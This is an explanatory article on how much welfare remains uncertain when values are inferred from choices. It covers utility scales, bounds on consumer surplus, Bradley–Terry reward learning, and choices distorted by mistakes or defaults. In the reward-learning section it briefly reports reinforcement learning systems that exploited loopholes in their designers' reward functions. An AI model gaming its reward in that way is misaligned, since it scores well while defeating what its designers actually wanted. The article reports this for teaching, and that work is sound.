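# How much welfare uncertainty remains when human values are inferred from choices and side information

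## What does it mean for choices to leave welfare uncertain?

Welfare economics studies how well off people are and which policies would make them better off. Nobody can observe well-being directly, so economists mostly infer it from choices. If a commuter takes the train when a bus is also running, economists conclude that the train was better for that commuter. Engineers who train artificial intelligence systems on human judgments rely on much the same inference. In both fields, a choice usually shows which option is better for a person but not how much better, because someone who slightly prefers the train and someone who dreads the bus will both take the train.

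The size of each person's gain or loss matters when a decision helps some people and hurts others. A planner who knows only who prefers what cannot add up the gains and losses, but can still ask how high or low total welfare could be given the choices people made. Sometimes that range is narrow enough to settle the decision.

### Utility and revealed preference

Utility is a number that represents how good an option is for a person. Economists once took it to measure pleasure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how they gave that up. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that, since no one could measure pleasure accurately, social scientists should study only which option a person ranks higher. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference through choice alone, with no reference to mental states. Few economists fully adopted his definition, but the method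 of revealed preference, which infers people's preferences from what they pick among the available options, remained in use. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026) explains that standard welfare economics then equates welfare with the satisfaction of those preferences, so long as they are coherent and stable. People also choose by mistake, so a choice may not show what is better for them, but we assume for now that it does.

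If a person picks A over B and B over C, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do their cubes, 27, 8 and 1. Choices without risk depend only on the ranking of the options, and any increasing transformation of the utilities (one that keeps larger numbers larger) preserves that ranking. No number of such choices can therefore show which set of utilities is right. But a welfare calculation needs the sizes of the differences between utilities, and these vary between the two sets. Moving from B to A adds as much welfare as moving from C to B in the first set, but almost three times as much in the second (19 against 7). Choices without risk therefore provide ordinal information, which only ranks the options, and not cardinal information, which also includes the sizes of the differences.

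Choices among lotteries supply some cardinal information. Frank Ramsey pioneered the approach in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in the 1940s. Offer the same person either B for certain, or a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and adjust p until the person is indifferent. If people value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, then

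u(B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C).

If u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1, then u(B) equals the value of p at which the person is indifferent. Indifference at p = 0.9 means that u(B) is nine tenths of the way from u(C) to u(A), which rules out both sets of numbers above.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though, because replacing u with a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, leaves every choice among lotteries the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zero points and degree sizes, but a temperature rise that is twice another on one scale is also twice as large on the other. Choices among lotteries therefore determine one person's utility except for its zero point and unit. With only two options, lotteries don't show how strongly a person prefers A to B, because that person wants the highest available probability of A whether the gap is trivial or enormous.

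### Adding up across people

The free unit becomes a serious problem once several people are involved. An option's average welfare is the mean of everyone's utility from it. Suppose that switching from B to A raises Ann's utility by 1 and lowers Ben's by 2, so the average falls by 0.5. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten, which is consistent with all her choices, including those between lotteries, the same switch raises the average by 4.

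To rule this out, one has to assume that a unit of utility means the same for Ann as for Ben, which is called interpersonal comparability. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem underlies modern social choice theory, regarded such comparisons as meaningless. Amartya Sen later worked out which comparisons each rule for collective decisions requires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Ranking options by total or average welfare requires a common unit but not a common zero, because a constant added to all of Ben's utilities cancels out when comparing two options.

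Choices do not supply a common unit for comparing different people's welfare. One convention scales everyone's utility so that their best option counts as 1 and their worst as 0. Critics object that this counts a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets their best option, which is not obviously fair. Any figure for average welfare, or any bound on it, depends on some assumption of this kind.

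### Identified sets and sampling error

Econometricians have terms for quantities that data narrow down but do not fully determine. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari 2020) surveys the field, much of which grew out of work that Charles Manski began in 1989. The identified set contains every value of a quantity that is consistent with the stated assumptions and with unlimited data of the kind at hand. A quantity is point identified if this set holds one value and partially identified if it holds several. Sharp bounds are the lowest and highest values in the set, and tightening them requires different data or further assumptions. Researchers sometimes use looser bounds that are easier to compute, but these may include values that the data exclude.

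One of Manski's examples concerns people who are homeless on a given date. Researchers want to know what share of them have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of the people they first interviewed. Suppose, for illustration, that they find 70%, and half of those have a home. That is 35% of the original group. Anywhere from none to all of the missing 30% might have homes, so the share lies between 35% and 65%. These bounds are sharp because every share in that range is possible, depending on how many of the missing people have homes.

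Interviewing ten times as many people would not narrow the range if 30% of them still disappeared. A larger sample reduces sampling error, the chance difference between the people in a sample and the population they come from. Molinari emphasises that an identification problem is different from sampling error and persists until someone collects better data. The researchers could instead assume that the people they lost resemble the people they found. This would narrow the range to a single figure, 50%, but their data could not test the assumption.

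### Learning a reward function from comparisons

The same problem arises in machine learning under other names. Reinforcement learning trains a system to behave in ways that earn a high score, and the rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. Designers find reward functions hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, for which no one can easily list everything that counts as doing well, and describes systems that exploited loopholes in the reward functions their designers wrote. Since about 2011, researchers have therefore shown people pairs of behaviours, asked which is better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. For a language model, the pair is usually two responses to the same prompt.

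To turn the answers into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers x to y as

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[u(x) − u(y)])).

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices depend on utility differences. With β = 1, two options of equal utility are each chosen half the time, an option that is better by 1 is chosen 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 is chosen 95% of the time. Conversely, a choice share p implies a utility gap of ln(p/(1 − p))/β.

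Random choices thus appear to yield the cardinal information that consistent choices lack. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour, made with Bradley–Terry noise, fix the reward of everything that can actually happen, while error-free comparisons reveal only an ordering. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. The result also assumes that β is known. A share of 73% fits a gap of 1 if β = 1, but also a gap of 0.1 if β = 10.

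There are good reasons to distrust the assumed form. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out that without assumptions about noise, choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences, not even which option a person prefers. For example, if a person perceives the advantage of x over the alternative as +1 on 60% of occasions and −2 on the other 40%, they pick x 60% of the time even though its average advantage is −0.2.

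Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, criticize the Bradley–Terry model on different grounds. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical information to dangerous advice. The two choice shares are almost equal, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements almost equal importance. They add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so there is no choice share from which to estimate how much better one response is. They also prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model. In their example, one model wins on two of three prompts by 0.2 each and loses on the third, a medical question, by 100. The example uses a single set of preferences, so the problem can arise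 without any disagreement between people.

### One hundred people and two options

Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. Assume that each person picks what is better for them, that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, and that each person's utility from A minus their utility from B lies between −1 and 1. A person's choice shows the sign of this difference, so it lies between 0 and 1 for those who chose A and between −1 and 0 for those who chose B.

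Write g for the average amount by which the 60 are better off with A, and h for the average amount by which the 40 are better off with B. The average advantage of A over the whole group is

0.6·g − 0.4·h.

Both g and h can be anything from 0 to 1, and the choices contain no further information about either.

| g (the 60 who chose A) | h (the 40 who chose B) | Average advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
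| 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The average advantage of A therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.6. Both bounds are sharp if indifferent people may pick either option. Majority rule selects A, but A gives lower average welfare than B whenever h is more than 1.5 times g. This happens in the second row of the table, where a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with a moderate one.

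A more lopsided vote moves this range without narrowing it. If 99 people had chosen A, the bounds would be −0.01 and 0.99, still one unit apart. Half that distance, 0.5, is the smallest worst-case error that any estimate of the average advantage can guarantee. The larger majority still makes A a much safer choice, because hardly any of the range is now below zero. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that ambiguity about a reward function is harmless when every candidate function leads to the same decision. With 60 votes against 40, A is better under some candidates and B is better under others.

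A bigger survey would not help much either. If the 100 people were a random sample from a city, the city's true share of A-choosers might plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and both bounds would shift with it. A sample of 10,000 with the same split would narrow that range to about 59% to 61%. The bounds would settle near −0.4 and 0.6 and stay there no matter how many more people took part.

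With β = 1, a standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert a 60% share into an advantage for A of about 0.41, whatever the values of g and h. It treats the 40 people who did not choose A as having made random errors about a ranking that everyone shares, when they may want something else. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that letting each person have their own utilities does not solve the problem. Even with only two options, two populations can produce identical choice shares and differ in average welfare, unless the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with its utility advantage. If that probability rose linearly from 0 at a difference of −1 to 1 at a difference of 1, a 60% share would imply an average advantage of exactly 0.2. The same 60% share is therefore consistent with an advantage of 0.41, 0.2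 or anything from −0.4 to 0.6, depending on the assumptions about how people choose.

### Side information

Better evidence about g and h has to come from something other than more choices between A and B, such as side information, which is evidence about utility besides the choice itself. People can rate each option on a scale or say how strongly they prefer one to the other, for instance by stating what they would pay for the better one. Researchers can also record how long a choice took, since people tend to decide faster when the options are further apart in utility, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues document. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) note that even experiments not designed to study timing often have the time stamps. Physiological measurements of the brain or the rest of the body are another kind of side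 information.

Each kind of evidence needs its own assumption to connect it to utility. Ratings, for example, support comparisons between people only if a given grade means the same thing to all of them. Brain measurements can distinguish between two accounts of how a person decides when both fit the person's choices equally well, but Zhu argues that no measurement of any kind can determine which standard to use for judging whether that person is better off.

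## How are the highest and lowest welfare consistent with purchases calculated?

The votes for A and B contained no information about the size of anyone's gain. Purchases contain some, because a person who buys a cinema ticket at $6 but not at $10 values it at between $6 and $10. Prices let economists measure in money how much an option is worth to someone. As before, we assume that people choose what is best for them.

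### The area beside a demand curve

Suppose a town's cinemas sell 60 tickets a day at $6 and 40 a day after the price rises to $10. We want to know how much worse off the increase makes their customers.

A customer who would pay up to $9 for a ticket gains $3 by buying it at $6. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, and the customer loses all of it when the price reaches $10. A customer who would pay up to $15 keeps buying and loses $4. In general, each cent added to the price costs a cent to everyone who still buys. The total loss is therefore the number of tickets sold at each price, added up over all the prices from $6 to $10:

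loss = ∫ D(p) dp, from p = 6 to p = 10.

Here the demand curve D(p) gives the number of tickets people would buy at price p. Economists draw price on the vertical axis, so the loss is the area between that axis and the curve.

Treating this area as a measure of welfare requires two assumptions about money. The first is that preferences are quasilinear, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person before and after the price rise. This is roughly true if tickets take up little of the person's budget. The second is that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which again assumes interpersonal comparability, with the dollar as the common unit. A planner who thinks a dollar matters more to poor customers can give their losses more weight.

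The cinemas' records contain only two points on the curve, D(6) = 60 and D(10) = 40. If demand never rises with price, then 40 to 60 tickets would sell at any price between $6 and $10, so the loss lies between 40 × 4 = $160 and 60 × 4 = $240. It is close to $160 if the customers behind the 20 lost sales valued a ticket at barely more than $6, and close to $240 if they would have paid almost $10. Kang and Vasserman (2022), in *Robust Bounds for Welfare Analysis*, point out that many empirical studies already report limits of this kind.

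The range is $80 wide, which is the price change ($4) times the fall in sales (20). It is therefore narrow whenever few people change their behaviour. For example, economists estimate that Britain's 1908 state pension raised the number of eligible workers who retired from about 558,000 to 614,000. Most pensioners would have retired anyway, so they gained the full pension. The others gained somewhere between nothing and the full pension, so workers gained between 0.91 and 1 shilling for every shilling paid out.

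Recording sales at more prices also narrows the range. If the cinemas had also tried $8 and sold 46 tickets, the loss would lie between $172 and $212. If the prices are evenly spaced, the width of the range is $80 divided by the number of steps, so it shrinks towards zero as more prices are added.

### Assumptions about the curve's shape

The extreme cases of $160 and $240 require 20 customers to all stop buying at once, which is hard to believe. Many economists draw a straight line between the two points, which gives a loss of $200. If all we know is that demand falls, $200 is also the safest estimate, because it can be off by at most $40, half the width of the range.

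Textbooks usually draw demand curves as convex, with sales that fall quickly at first and then more slowly. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between the two points, so the loss lies between $160 and the $200 given by the straight line. The safest estimate is now $180. If demand is concave, with sales that fall slowly at first and then quickly, the loss lies between $200 and $240.

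Kang and Vasserman prove that other popular curves are extreme in the same way. Many trade economists use a constant-elasticity curve, on which each 1% rise in price changes sales by the same percentage. They also often assume Marshall's second law, which says that buyers become more responsive, in percentage terms, as the price rises. Among curves that obey this law, the constant-elasticity curve always gives the smallest loss, which is $194 for the cinemas.

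These results have a common geometric explanation. A constant-elasticity curve becomes a straight line when both price and quantity are on logarithmic scales. Under Marshall's second law, the true curve bends outwards from the straight line through the two observed points, so the line gives the lowest loss. Limits on elasticity become limits on slope, so every permitted curve lies inside a parallelogram with the observed points at opposite corners. The upper boundary gives the highest loss and the lower boundary the lowest. Each boundary has one kink, where elasticity switches from one limit to the other.

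| Assumption about demand between $6 and $10 | Lowest loss | Highest loss | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rises with price | $160 | $240 | $40 |
| Convex | $160 | $200 | $20 |
| Concave | $200 | $240 | $20 |
| Elasticity between −1.2 and −0.4 | $184 | $204 | $10 |
| Marshall's second law | $194 | $240 | $23 |
| Marshall's second law and convex | $194 | $200 | $3 |

The two recorded prices cannot be used to test either assumption behind the last row. Almost all of that row's extra precision comes from the economist's assumptions rather than the data.

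Kang and Vasserman apply the same two assumptions to the 2018 US tariffs. They calculate that the year's deadweight loss, the part of buyers' losses that the government does not collect as revenue, was between $12.6 billion and $16.8 billion. Earlier studies had assumed either straight-line or constant-elasticity demand, which give the two ends of this range. The limits are almost equal in the early months, when tariffs were few and small, and move apart as the tariffs grow. The upper limit also depends heavily on convexity. If we drop that assumption and let elasticity vary by just 5% around its average, the highest possible loss exceeds the convex limit from October onwards.

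### How wrong would the curve have to be?

A planner often needs to know only whether a policy does more good than harm. *Robustness Measures for Welfare Analysis* (Kang and Vasserman, 2025) therefore calculates how far the true demand curve must differ from the assumed one to overturn a conclusion.

Suppose that the cinemas' extra revenue would pay for repairs that customers value at $210. A straight-line curve puts their loss at $200, so the repairs seem worthwhile. Along that line, each extra dollar on the price costs 5 sales. Now let the slope vary between 5 × (1 − r) and 5/(1 − r) sales per dollar, where r = 0 permits only the straight line and r = 1 permits any falling curve. The highest possible loss is then

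200 + 40·r/(2 − r).

This reaches $210 at r = 0.4, where the slope can range from 3 to 8.3 sales per dollar. The conclusion also holds if the slope varies less than that. A second measure does the same for curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

Their 2022 draft applies a similar test to a real policy, a Californian programme that gives poorer households a 20% discount on gas. Robert Hahn and Robert Metcalfe had estimated that these households gained $5.1 million, other households lost $3.1 million by paying more, and administration cost about $7 million, for a net loss of $4.8 million. Kang and Vasserman found that the programme still could not produce a net gain even if elasticities varied by more than 50% around their estimated values. This conclusion is robust largely because the administrative cost does not depend on the demand curve. If the programme were cheaper to run, a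 smaller change in the curve could turn the net loss into a net gain.

### Adding the sellers

Consumer surplus leaves out the cinemas' owners. The tariff calculation could ignore sellers only because it assumed they lost nothing, as foreign producers' prices had barely changed. In *Robust Welfare under Imperfect Competition*, Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2026) drop this assumption and allow for uncertainty about pass-through, which is how much the price rises for each dollar of tax, and about market power, which they measure from 0 (perfect competition) to 1 (monopoly).

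Suppose that a $5 tax on tickets caused the $4 price rise, and that each dollar of tax added 80 cents to the price. If L is the buyers' loss and m is the sellers' market power, the sellers' surplus changes by

L × (1 − 1.25 − m).

The sellers gain L from higher prices, lose 1.25 × L to the tax, and lose m × L in profit on the tickets they no longer sell. With perfect competition and L between $194 and $200, sellers lose between $48 and $50. If m could be as high as 0.2, roughly the value for five equal firms that compete by choosing how much to sell, they could lose up to $90. In this example, uncertainty about competition affects the estimate of sellers' losses far more than uncertainty about demand does.

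Pass-through may also change as the tax rises. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer show that if it stays within known limits, the extreme cases are again simple, with pass-through at one limit up to some price and at the other above it.

### One shopper and several goods

The demand curve for a single product is little help in studying someone who buys many things at changing prices. Economists instead use revealed preference, which doesn't require quasilinear preferences or an assumed demand curve. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost less, the one they bought is better for them.

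In a simple example, a shopper makes two trips. On the first, bread costs $1 a loaf and milk $2 a litre, and the shopper buys 10 loaves and 1 litre for $12. On the second, both cost $1, and the shopper buys 2 loaves and 9 litres for $11. A basket of 7 loaves and 2 litres would have cost $11 on the first trip and $9 on the second, less than the shopper spent each time, so both purchases are better than this basket.

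The purchases must not contradict each other. If a chain of choices shows that basket x is at least as good as y, no choice may show that y is strictly better than x. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases pass this test exactly when each basket k can be given a utility U(k), and each trip a positive value of money λ(k), such that for every pair of baskets

U(l) ≤ U(k) + λ(k) × (cost of l − cost of k, both at the prices of trip k).

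Switching from basket k to basket l cannot add more utility than the extra money was worth. These inequalities are linear once the purchases are known, so a computer can solve them quickly even for many shopping trips.

Hal Varian used such inequalities in 1982 to compare baskets that nobody had bought. For example, a new basket of 6 loaves and 5 litres has one loaf fewer and three more litres than the one with 7 loaves and 2 litres, so the purchases alone do not show which is better for our shopper. But suppose that utility is concave, meaning that a mixture of two baskets is worth at least the average of what they are worth separately. The new basket is exactly halfway between the two purchases, and both of those are better than 7 loaves and 2 litres, so the new basket must be better too.

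Varian's method reaches the same answer using prices. With concave utility, every basket is a best buy at some prices. If the new basket were no better than 7 loaves and 2 litres, both purchases would be better than it, so both would have to cost more at the prices that make it a best buy. The first purchase has 4 more loaves and 4 fewer litres than the new basket, so it costs more only if a loaf costs more than a litre of milk. The second has 4 fewer loaves and 4 more litres, so it costs more only if a litre costs more than a loaf. No prices satisfy both conditions, so the new basket must be better than 7 loaves and 2 litres.

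Chambers and Echenique (2025) prove in *Empirical welfare economics* that mixing baskets in this way captures everything that concavity adds. One basket beats another under every increasing, concave utility function that fits the purchases only if the first is a mixture of baskets revealed to be at least as good as the second, with at least one of them strictly better. Purchases can never refute concavity because, by Afriat's theorem, any purchases that fit some increasing utility function also fit a concave one. Like the assumptions about demand curves, concavity narrows the identified set without any evidence in its favour.

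Chambers and Echenique also ask which ways of dividing goods among a group could be efficient, meaning that no other division makes someone better off and nobody worse off. One of their examples shows why judging two policies separately is risky. Suppose Ben's purchases show that he prefers a mixture of bread and milk to either alone, while nothing is known about Ann. If Ann has one loaf of bread and Ben has four litres of milk, the division is efficient only if Ann prefers a loaf to a litre, because otherwise they should swap her loaf for one of his litres. If Ann has one litre and Ben has four loaves, the division is efficient only if she prefers a litre to a loaf. Either division could be efficient, but not both. The best cases for two policies may therefore rest on contradictory assumptions about Ann. To compare the policies, one should calculate the highest and lowest values of the difference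 between them, using the same utility functions for both.

### Many households, each seen once

Most surveys record each household's purchases only once. This does not affect estimates of the average loss from a price rise if there are no income effects (changes in what people buy as they become richer or poorer), because the area beside the average demand curve is the average of the areas beside everyone's own curves. Income effects make it a problem, because a price rise costs heavy buyers more than light buyers, and the two groups may react differently to being poorer.

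Economists then usually measure the loss by the compensating variation, the extra income that would make a household as well off as before the price rise. Maes and Malhotra (2023), in *Robust Hicksian Welfare Analysis under Individual Heterogeneity*, approximate it for one household as

Δp·q + ½(Δp)²·(s + q·b),

where Δp is the price rise, q is the quantity the household bought before it, s is the change in purchases per dollar of price (usually negative), and b is the change in purchases per dollar of income. The first term is the extra cost of the old purchases, and the rest corrects for the household's response. Averages of q and s are easy to estimate. The product q·b is harder, since its average depends on whether the households that buy most are also the ones that respond most to income.

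Maes and Malhotra report that Jerry Hausman and Whitney Newey showed in 2016 that one-off surveys cannot determine the exact average loss, however many households take part. A survey shows the spread of purchases at each price and income, but not how each household's purchases would change if its price or income changed. Hausman and Newey also derived bounds that hold if b lies within known limits for every household. If the cinemas' demand curve is a straight line and each extra dollar of income leads a household to buy between 0 and 0.05 more tickets, or up to 30 cents' worth, the approximation puts the total compensating variation between $200 and $224, even though the demand curve is known exactly.

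Maes and Malhotra narrow such ranges by using the spread of purchases. If purchases vary more among richer households than among poorer ones, heavy buyers must respond more strongly to income than light buyers do. The covariance between a household's purchases, q, and their response to income, b, equals half the rate at which the variance of purchases rises with income. The average of q·b can therefore be estimated, and so can the average loss from a small price change. For large price changes, the formula is only an approximation, and the uncertainty Hausman and Newey identified remains.

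They tested the method on British household budget surveys. For both food and services, the bounds based only on limits to income effects were so wide that they included the crude estimate that ignores changes in behaviour. Treating the population as one representative household gave a result that differed from their second-order estimate by 1.4% for food and 25.5% for services. A model that let tastes differ but made spending on each good proportional to income had errors of 32.4% and 34.6%. Getting income effects right seems to have mattered more here than allowing for different tastes, especially for food.

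One can also bound the share of households that a price change makes better off, without measuring anyone's gain. Maes and Malhotra mention work by Rahul Deb, Yuichi Kitamura, John Quah and Jörg Stoye on revealed preferences over prices, which compares price lists instead of baskets. If a household's old basket costs less at the new prices, the household is better off, because it can buy the same things with money left over. If its new basket would have cost less at the old prices, it is worse off.

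Suppose that bread becomes cheaper and milk becomes more expensive while incomes stay the same. In a survey before the change, 30% of households bought baskets that would cost less at the new prices. In a survey of different households after the change, 45% bought baskets that would have cost less at the old prices. If both surveys represent the same population with the same tastes, between 30% and 55% of households are better off. Like the vote between A and B, this range shows how many households gain, but not how much.

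### Why a choice between a few options can reveal more

Now suppose the cinemas' customers come from a group of 100 people, each of whom buys one ticket or none. When the price rises from $6 to $10, 40 people keep buying and lose $4 each, 40 never bought and lose nothing, and 20 stop buying and lose between $0 and $4 each. The total loss is again between $160 and $240, but we now also know much about how the losses are spread.

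Selling tickets at every price between $6 and $10 would supply the missing purchase data. Without income effects, the share of people who lose more than $2 is the share who would still buy at $8. With income effects, it is the share who would buy at $8 if they also had $2 more income. The extra $2 would let them buy the ticket and have as much money left as they originally had after paying $6. If they prefer this to keeping the $2 and going without, $2 is not enough to compensate them for losing the ticket.

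The same argument works for every amount between $0 and $4, so choice shares at enough prices and incomes point-identify the whole distribution of losses, even when tastes differ in unknown ways. Maes and Malhotra credit this result to economists including John Dagsvik, Anders Karlström and Debopam Bhattacharya. The result holds only if groups facing different prices and incomes have the same mix of tastes, as they would in an experiment that assigned prices and incomes at random.

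The result no longer holds if people can buy two tickets. To find the share of people whose loss is at most $2, we would need to know how many would buy nothing if they had $2 more income, one ticket cost $8 and two cost $14. Cinemas that charge the same for every ticket never offer those prices, since two tickets at $8 each cost $16. Maes and Malhotra argue that, in general, identification fails when the options are ordered quantities of the same good, because their relative prices never vary. Goods that people can buy in any amount, such as petrol, are the limiting case, where the steps between quantities become very small, which is why Hausman and Newey found only bounds. Quantity discounts offered at random would provide some of the missing evidence.

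## What can be inferred when choices may be mistakes?

People often fail to choose what is best for them, which the calculations so far have ignored. They keep whatever option is already ticked on a form, overlook products, misread prices and put off decisions that matter to them. If a choice may be a mistake, we can't even be sure which option is better for the person who made it. How much we can still infer from the choice depends on what we assume about the mistakes.

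### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals if we assume nothing about mistakes. They split a person into two parts. A reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. A planner p is a decision procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete account of what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer who sees the policy π must find a pair for which

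p(R) = π.

Every possible reward function can be paired with some planner to produce the observed policy. A commuter who always catches the train may prefer the train and pick the better option, or prefer the bus and always pick the worse one. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R produce a policy, then −R produces the same policy when paired with an anti-rational planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, because the two minus signs cancel. The commuter may also want nothing at all and board the train by reflex.

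Watching the commuter for longer does not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. In the vote between A and B, if votes may be mistakes, each person's utility difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1 whichever way they voted, and so could the average advantage of A. When we assumed that everyone voted correctly, the range for the average was half as wide, from −0.4 to 0.6.

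When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner p and a reward R, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes p and R needs only one more step, applying p to R, to produce the policy π, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some useless pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that carries out π whatever the reward. Another, which implies that the person never makes a mistake, combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else with a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward.

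A sensible pair has to contain more detail, including the size of each of a person's biases. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a sensible pair is probably more complex than the useless pairs, but they offer this only as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They are on firmer ground in showing that simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact reverse, since adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program. Both claims require a programming language in which basic steps such as negation are short to write, because one could always invent a language that gives the true pair a one-letter name.

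Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inference needs normative assumptions, which are claims about what people want or how they go wrong that no observation of behaviour could supply. One such assumption, that people don't systematically pick what they like least, rules out the anti-rational commuter. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. However, these judgements are not stable. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle in decision theory, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side.

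The paper leaves open which assumptions to adopt. It describes one promising attempt in machine learning, which starts from a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit systematically irrational behaviour. Economists have mostly taken a more modest approach, adopting a weak assumption about mistakes and working out what range of preferences or welfare remains possible.

### Ranking only what people choose consistently

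Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, describes a criterion that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009. It ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person's choice between them changes with how the options are presented, the criterion leaves them unranked.

In money terms, this gives an interval instead of a single number. Suppose a cinema's website sells seat reservations. When the site adds one automatically, a customer keeps it at any price up to $5. When customers have to add it themselves, the same customer does so only at prices up to $2. Under both designs, the customer prefers the reservation to any amount below $2 and prefers any amount above $5 to the reservation. Between these amounts, the preference depends on the design, so the compensation for losing a free reservation is somewhere from $2 to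 $5.

Researchers can narrow the interval if they have grounds to trust one presentation more than another. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when shops included sales tax in the posted price instead of adding it at the till. They assumed that the choices made with the tax included revealed what shoppers wanted. It is much harder to say which version of the cinema's website reveals what a customer wants.

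The criterion also fails when people make the same mistake every time. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, give a pattern of choices, illustrated here with three dresses. A shopper picks red over green, green over blue and blue over red, and picks red when all three are on offer. The criterion ranks red above green and green above blue, and leaves red and blue unranked. One explanation is that the shopper prefers red to green and green to blue, but overlooks red when the only alternative is blue. Another is that the shopper likes green best, then blue, then red, but notices only the red dress whenever red and green are both on offer. If the second explanation is right, the criterion ranks red and green the wrong way round.

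Such ambiguity is common in real data. Akgün and Gerasimou reanalysed an online experiment in which 277 people chose a knitted dress from every possible set of two, three or four. For 82 of them, no ranking of the dresses fitted all their choices. A model of limited attention fitted all the choices of 75 of these 82, but an average of 1,932 combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention fitted each person equally well. Akgün and Gerasimou reduced this average to about 8 by dropping any combination if another with the same ranking had the person noticing more of the options. This rule is a normative assumption, because it favours explanations that make people look more rational.

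The good fit is also weak evidence for the model, which can also explain 37% of computer-generated random choices. If we instead assume that each of the 82 people has one fixed ranking and makes a few mistakes, an average of only 1.5 rankings fit each person's choices about equally well. This explanation is more precise, but the choices alone cannot show that it is correct.

### Choices that follow the default

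Bernheim and Rangel's criterion requires seeing the same person choose under different conditions, but most datasets show each person only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method for such data. Suppose that 40% of new employees join a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 90% when the employer enrols them unless they opt out. The method makes four assumptions:

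- The default does not change which option an employee prefers.
- Employees hired under the two policies are alike, as they would be if the employer assigned policies at random.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what they choose.
- Nobody defies the default by enrolling only when they have to opt in.

The 40% of employees who opt in would also be enrolled if enrolment were automatic, and the 10% who opt out of automatic enrolment would not join if they had to opt in. The remaining 50% follow the default. Half of the employees therefore choose consistently, and 80% of that half prefer enrolment. The other half's choices contain no information about what they prefer, so between 40% and 90% of all employees prefer enrolment.

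The range is wider if some people may defy the default. They could make up at most 10% of employees, the share who opt out when enrolment is automatic. If they make up the full 10%, only 30% of employees always enrol and everyone else's choice changes with the default, so the share who prefer enrolment could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Defiance can even hide the default's effect. If 55% enrol under each policy, the default seems not to matter, but the same figures would result if 10% always enrol, 45% follow the default and 45% defy it. As few as 10% might then prefer enrolment, even though a majority enrols under both policies.

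The 50% who follow the default also make average welfare less certain. Suppose that nobody defies the default and that each employee's gain from enrolling is between −1 and 1. The gain is at least 0 for those who always enrol, at most 0 for those who never do, and anything from −1 to 1 for the rest. The average gain therefore lies between −0.6 and 0.9, a half-width of 0.75, compared with 0.5 if every choice were correct.

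To narrow the range, we need to know how the employees who follow the default compare with the others. The table shows what several assumptions imply for this example and for data from a real pension plan that Goldin and Reck studied. In all rows except the first, we assume that nobody defies the default.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Prefer enrolment in the example | Prefer enrolment in the real plan |
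|---|---|---|
| None, and others may defy it | 30–100% | 35–100% |
| None | 40–90% | 49–86% |
| No keener on enrolment than the others | 40–80% | 49–78% |
| As keen as the others | 80% | 78% |
| As keen as others with similar characteristics | 76% | 75% |
| They have little at stake | 70% | 69% |

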